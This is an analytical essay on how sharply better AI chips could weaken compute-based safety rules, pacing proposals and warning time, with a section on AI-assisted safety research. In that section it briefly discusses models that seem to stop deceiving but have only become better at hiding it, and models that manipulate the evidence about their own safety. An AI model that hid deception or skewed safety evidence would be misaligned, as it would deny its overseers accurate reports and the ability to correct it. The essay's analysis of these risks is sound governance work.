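If a better chip let a developer train a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, the original rules would have required three tests along the way at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a chip that only ran an existing model faster would not have triggered any tests, because effective compute measures what goes into training.

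The later versions are more flexible but less definite. OpenAI's version covers any significant change in deployment that makes its earlier assessment of a model "no longer reasonably applicable". Running the model 50 times faster might qualify, but OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features. The question is already a practical one because OpenAI has offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to ten times its usual speed.

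Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A faster version of the same model might not meet either condition, though the next regular report, at most six months later, would still cover it.

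In one case, though, Anthropic's policy does take the cost of running a model into account. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model that could do all their work at 20 times their cost would not cross the threshold. On a chip that ran it for a tenth of the price, the same model would cost only twice as much as the staff, and it would cross the threshold without any change to its weights.

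The threshold's other condition is that AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is automating research. If computing and algorithms together normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year to meet it. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This matters in a plateau, when AI could be doing most of the research while a shortage of computing held back progress. A cheaper chip might then suddenly speed up progress, and Anthropic would have to decide whether automation or additional computing had caused it. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

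How a developer tests also affects whether old results remain useful. If testers gave a model eight hours to break into a simulated network, a chip ten times as fast would let it do 80 hours' work in that time. If they gave it a fixed number of tokens, the chip wouldn't change the result, but attackers could afford more tokens than the testers had allowed. A developer could address both problems by repeating its tests whenever the cost or speed of running a model improved by a set factor. None of the three frameworks has such a rule in the versions above.

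### Pauses and the hardware overhang

A pause in training could give safety researchers more time. The hardware overhang argument against pauses is that chips would keep improving, and developers could use all the improvement at once when the pause ended.

Suppose governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, which cost about $174 million at the rental price used earlier. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $24 million after five years and $3.2 million after ten. A rogue developer could then train a model with ten times the capped amount of computation for about $32 million, or for $3.2 million with a specialized chip that was another ten times better.

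The jump at the end of a legal pause would be smaller than these prices suggest. After five years, a developer with the same budget could buy about 7.3 times as much computing. Training computation was growing fivefold a year before the pause, so this would equal about 1.2 years of progress. If the developer also had the tenfold chip, the jump would equal about 2.7 years. It would still be more than two years behind where it would have been without a pause, but it would cover those 2.7 years of progress in one step, with no intermediate models to test. A developer that had saved money or chips could jump further.

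In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies whose progress had stopped and restarted, and found no clear example. This is some evidence against the argument, because if overhangs were common, he should have found one. But few of those technologies depended on an input that was improving as quickly as AI chips and that developers could start using immediately.

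Research missed during a pause could also reduce the jump. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress as depending on training computation and on algorithms, which researchers improve by running experiments. In this model, halving the growth of computing halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a pause stopped both experiments and large training runs, developers could catch up on training computation afterward but would still have years of experiments to run. The model rules out AI that improves itself through better software alone, which many people consider the most likely route to a fast takeoff.

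The size of the overhang would also depend on how governments enforced the pause. A ban on training might reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement. But one option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to require companies to use all their computing power for inference. That would sustain demand for chips, especially those that only run models. Once the pause ended, developers could use these chips for much of their reinforcement learning.

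### Slowing down without stopping

In late 2026 the debate moved from pauses to "pacing", which means controlling how fast AI advances. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises over time. A rising cap would let developers use better chips gradually, so less overhang would build up.

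In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause but proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself. A model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use it to improve future models. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

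A waiting period would limit the benefit of a faster chip, because the chip wouldn't shorten the wait. Suppose it takes 90 days to train a model that then helps to build the next one. With a 60-day wait, each round takes 150 days. A chip that trained models ten times as fast would cut this to 69 days, making each round about 2.2 times as fast. In practice the wait would slow progress less than this, because older models could use the new chips for research in the meantime.

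Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts and assume that developers follow the rule throughout the takeoff. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

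In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing used to make models more capable. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration by a year.

A much better chip would weaken this cap, because the cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to this research, not the amount. If a company's total computing power grew tenfold, 15% of it would be one and a half times everything the company has now. In an example by Dean and Larsen on the proposal's website, a company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power for this research. If that company's computing power grew tenfold, it could obey the 15% cap and still use more than twice as much for this research as it does now.

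The auditors would also have to decide how much to count an hour on each type of chip. Dean and Larsen's method weights chips differently, but a chip like Taalas's HC1, which has one model built into its wiring, would be hard to weight fairly.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models whose perplexity fell below a certain level until they could monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other methods, partly because developers could manipulate the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses advances made after the first stage of training.

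| Limit | Effect of a tenfold better chip |
|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | The largest legal run gets cheaper and faster, but no bigger |
| Share of computing used for capabilities research | The research gets up to ten times as much computing |
| Waiting period for new models | The wait stays the same, but older models can do more during it |
| Perplexity | The limit stays the same, but developers can add more reinforcement learning and inference |

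In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on the share of computing used for AI R&D as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods before deployment, and would ideally use both. The possibility of a sudden hardware gain is another reason to combine them. Regulators could also set the cap as a fixed amount of computing and raise it on a schedule, so that a new chip wouldn't raise it automatically.

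### Altman's argument for moving early

Sam Altman used the overhang argument to defend OpenAI's approach in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He wrote that the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival would make slow improvement more likely because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden expansion.

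A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand AI chip production. Critics said this would undercut his own argument, because if a shortage of chips kept the takeoff slow, building far more chips would make it faster.

Altman's defenders replied in an internet forum exchange that an overhang consists of chips or manufacturing advances that nobody has yet used for AI. If developers used each new chip immediately, they would see what a little more computing did before they added more. The defenders argued that the real danger would come from neglecting AI while computing got cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, then after 20 years $27 billion would buy as much as $7 trillion does now, and someone could suddenly spend it all on AI.

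The critics answered that the relevant comparison was between OpenAI with Altman's chip project and OpenAI without it. They said developers were already using AI chips as fast as they could get them, so the project wouldn't prevent a period of neglect. It would only increase the number of chips that existed when someone found a much better method.

The defenders also argued that specialized chips would be safer than flexible ones. A chip designed for today's models might not work well for a very different kind of AI, so it wouldn't add to the overhang if someone invented one. The critics objected that new factories would make whatever sold best, including flexible chips. Even if the new factories made only specialized chips, other factories would have more capacity to make flexible ones.

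The critics of Altman's chip plans have the better case, because his argument depends on chips being scarce when AGI arrives. The defenders are partly right about specialization, since chips with one model built into their wiring could not switch to a better one. But OpenAI's Jalapeño can run any language model, so a developer with a large stock of these chips could run many copies of a new model as soon as it finished training. Altman wrote in January 2025 that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible than it had a couple of years earlier.

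### Using AI for safety research

Some safety plans depend on AI doing much of the safety research. A chip that made models cheaper to run would help both this research and research on making models more capable. If both sped up equally, the chip would not by itself put safety further behind, but people would have less time to respond to the findings of either.

Faster inference would probably help some safety work a great deal. A developer could use one model to read everything another model writes and does, search for prompts that make a model misbehave, or check code for sabotage. These tasks use many tokens, so developers may currently check only a sample because of the cost.

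Other safety research is harder to speed up because nobody has a reliable way to check the results. Researchers can measure a model's progress in mathematics by counting correct answers, but when a model seems to have stopped deceiving people, they have to rule out that it has just become better at hiding the deception. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and that they might manipulate it.

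Suppose AI does six weeks of a ten-week safety project and people spend the other four checking the results. A chip that made the AI ten times as fast would cut the project to 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If a ten-week project to improve capabilities needed only one week of human checking, the same chip would cut it to 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of 5.3 times. These numbers are invented, but safety would fall behind capabilities whenever it needed more human judgement.

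How developers divide their computing may matter more than the chip. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, which includes safety. Running both on better chips would leave the ratio at 16 to 1. The company could change the ratio by reserving the new chips for safety work.

The type of chip would matter too. A chip that could run only one older model would suit safety research unusually well, because testers would have had time to study that model and nobody could use the chip to run its more dangerous successor. The chip would be much less useful if the safety work needed the newest models' abilities.

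Lifland doubts that safety researchers will learn how to control AI far more capable than people within a year or two, even with AI's help, and calls companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". If Lifland is right, safety research would still take years even if a chip doubled its pace, and a developer that used the same chip to advance its models might not wait for the results.

### Reasons for calm

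A new chip is unlikely to surprise everyone, since news of OpenAI's chip plans came out almost three years before Jalapeño's results. At that pace, a developer following Anthropic's current schedule would publish several risk reports between a chip's announcement and its widespread use.

The supply of computing power would also grow in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will build some, see what it earns and then decide whether to build more. Larger projects also take longer to finish. During a plateau, investors would have even more reason to be cautious, because recent spending would have produced disappointing gains.

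Rivals could also respond. Jalapeño's faster memory was the same generation that Nvidia was about to ship in its Rubin GPUs. When several companies buy from the same factories and memory makers, a lasting lead has to come mainly from design. The measured gains of AI chips that can run large models have mostly been small multiples.

A plateau might leave safety researchers with more time overall. At the pace of recent years, training computation grows tenfold in about 1.4 years. If progress stalled for five years and a tenfold gain in computation then came all at once, researchers would have gained more than three extra years to study existing models. They would benefit only if they kept working, and their funders kept supporting them, during the plateau, when AI might seem less urgent.

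### Reasons for concern

Outsiders can see that a company is making a chip without knowing how well it performs. A company that owns both the model and the chip doesn't have to sell either, so it could keep the chip's performance secret. Google already designs both, and OpenAI is starting to. Like the Monero miners who hid their custom chips, a company might gain more by using its chips than by selling them.

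A gain that looks modest worldwide could be very large for one company. Suppose a developer owns a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which normally doubles in a year. If the developer used a tenth of that year's chip production to make chips ten times as good, its computing power would grow 11-fold while everyone else's doubled. Its share of the world total would rise from 10% to about 38%.

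Such a lead might become more valuable as AI improves. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that extra computing increasingly speeds up research because it can run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack puts the US advantage over China at about nine to one and concludes that this is probably enough for the US to slow down. But China could cancel that advantage if it alone had a chip ten times better and could make enough of them.

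Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a model past its threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The promise would apply if a specialized chip gave Anthropic such a lead, but it doesn't bind other developers, and it lapses if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

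AI-assisted design could shorten the warning time. Factories and power supplies would still cause delays, but a software improvement could take effect within weeks on chips developers already own, as it did with the RSA factoring records. A new training method that suited existing inference chips could spread just as quickly, without any new factory orders to give advance warning.

### What evidence would favour each view

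OpenAI's second chip will provide early evidence of how much warning outsiders can expect. If it takes as long as Jalapeño, the company's first chip, to go from the first hiring to large-scale use, there will be more reason for calm. If AI helps OpenAI finish the design in a few months and produce the chip in volume within a year, outsiders will have much less warning than they had with Jalapeño.

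The most useful evidence may be inside the companies. Regular figures on how much computing a developer has, how fast its internal models run and how much each token costs would reveal a sudden gain even if the chip were secret. Amodei wants the law to require developers to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. There would be reason for concern if these evaluators found internal models running many times faster than the versions customers use, or if a developer refused them access.

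Testing a hardwired chip on a leading model would also help settle the question. If the chip ran a trillion-parameter model tens of times more cheaply than current GPUs, with the long prompts that agents use, it would show that a large gain is possible where it matters most. If its advantage shrank to two or three times under those conditions, ordinary chips would catch up in about two or three years at their present rate of improvement.
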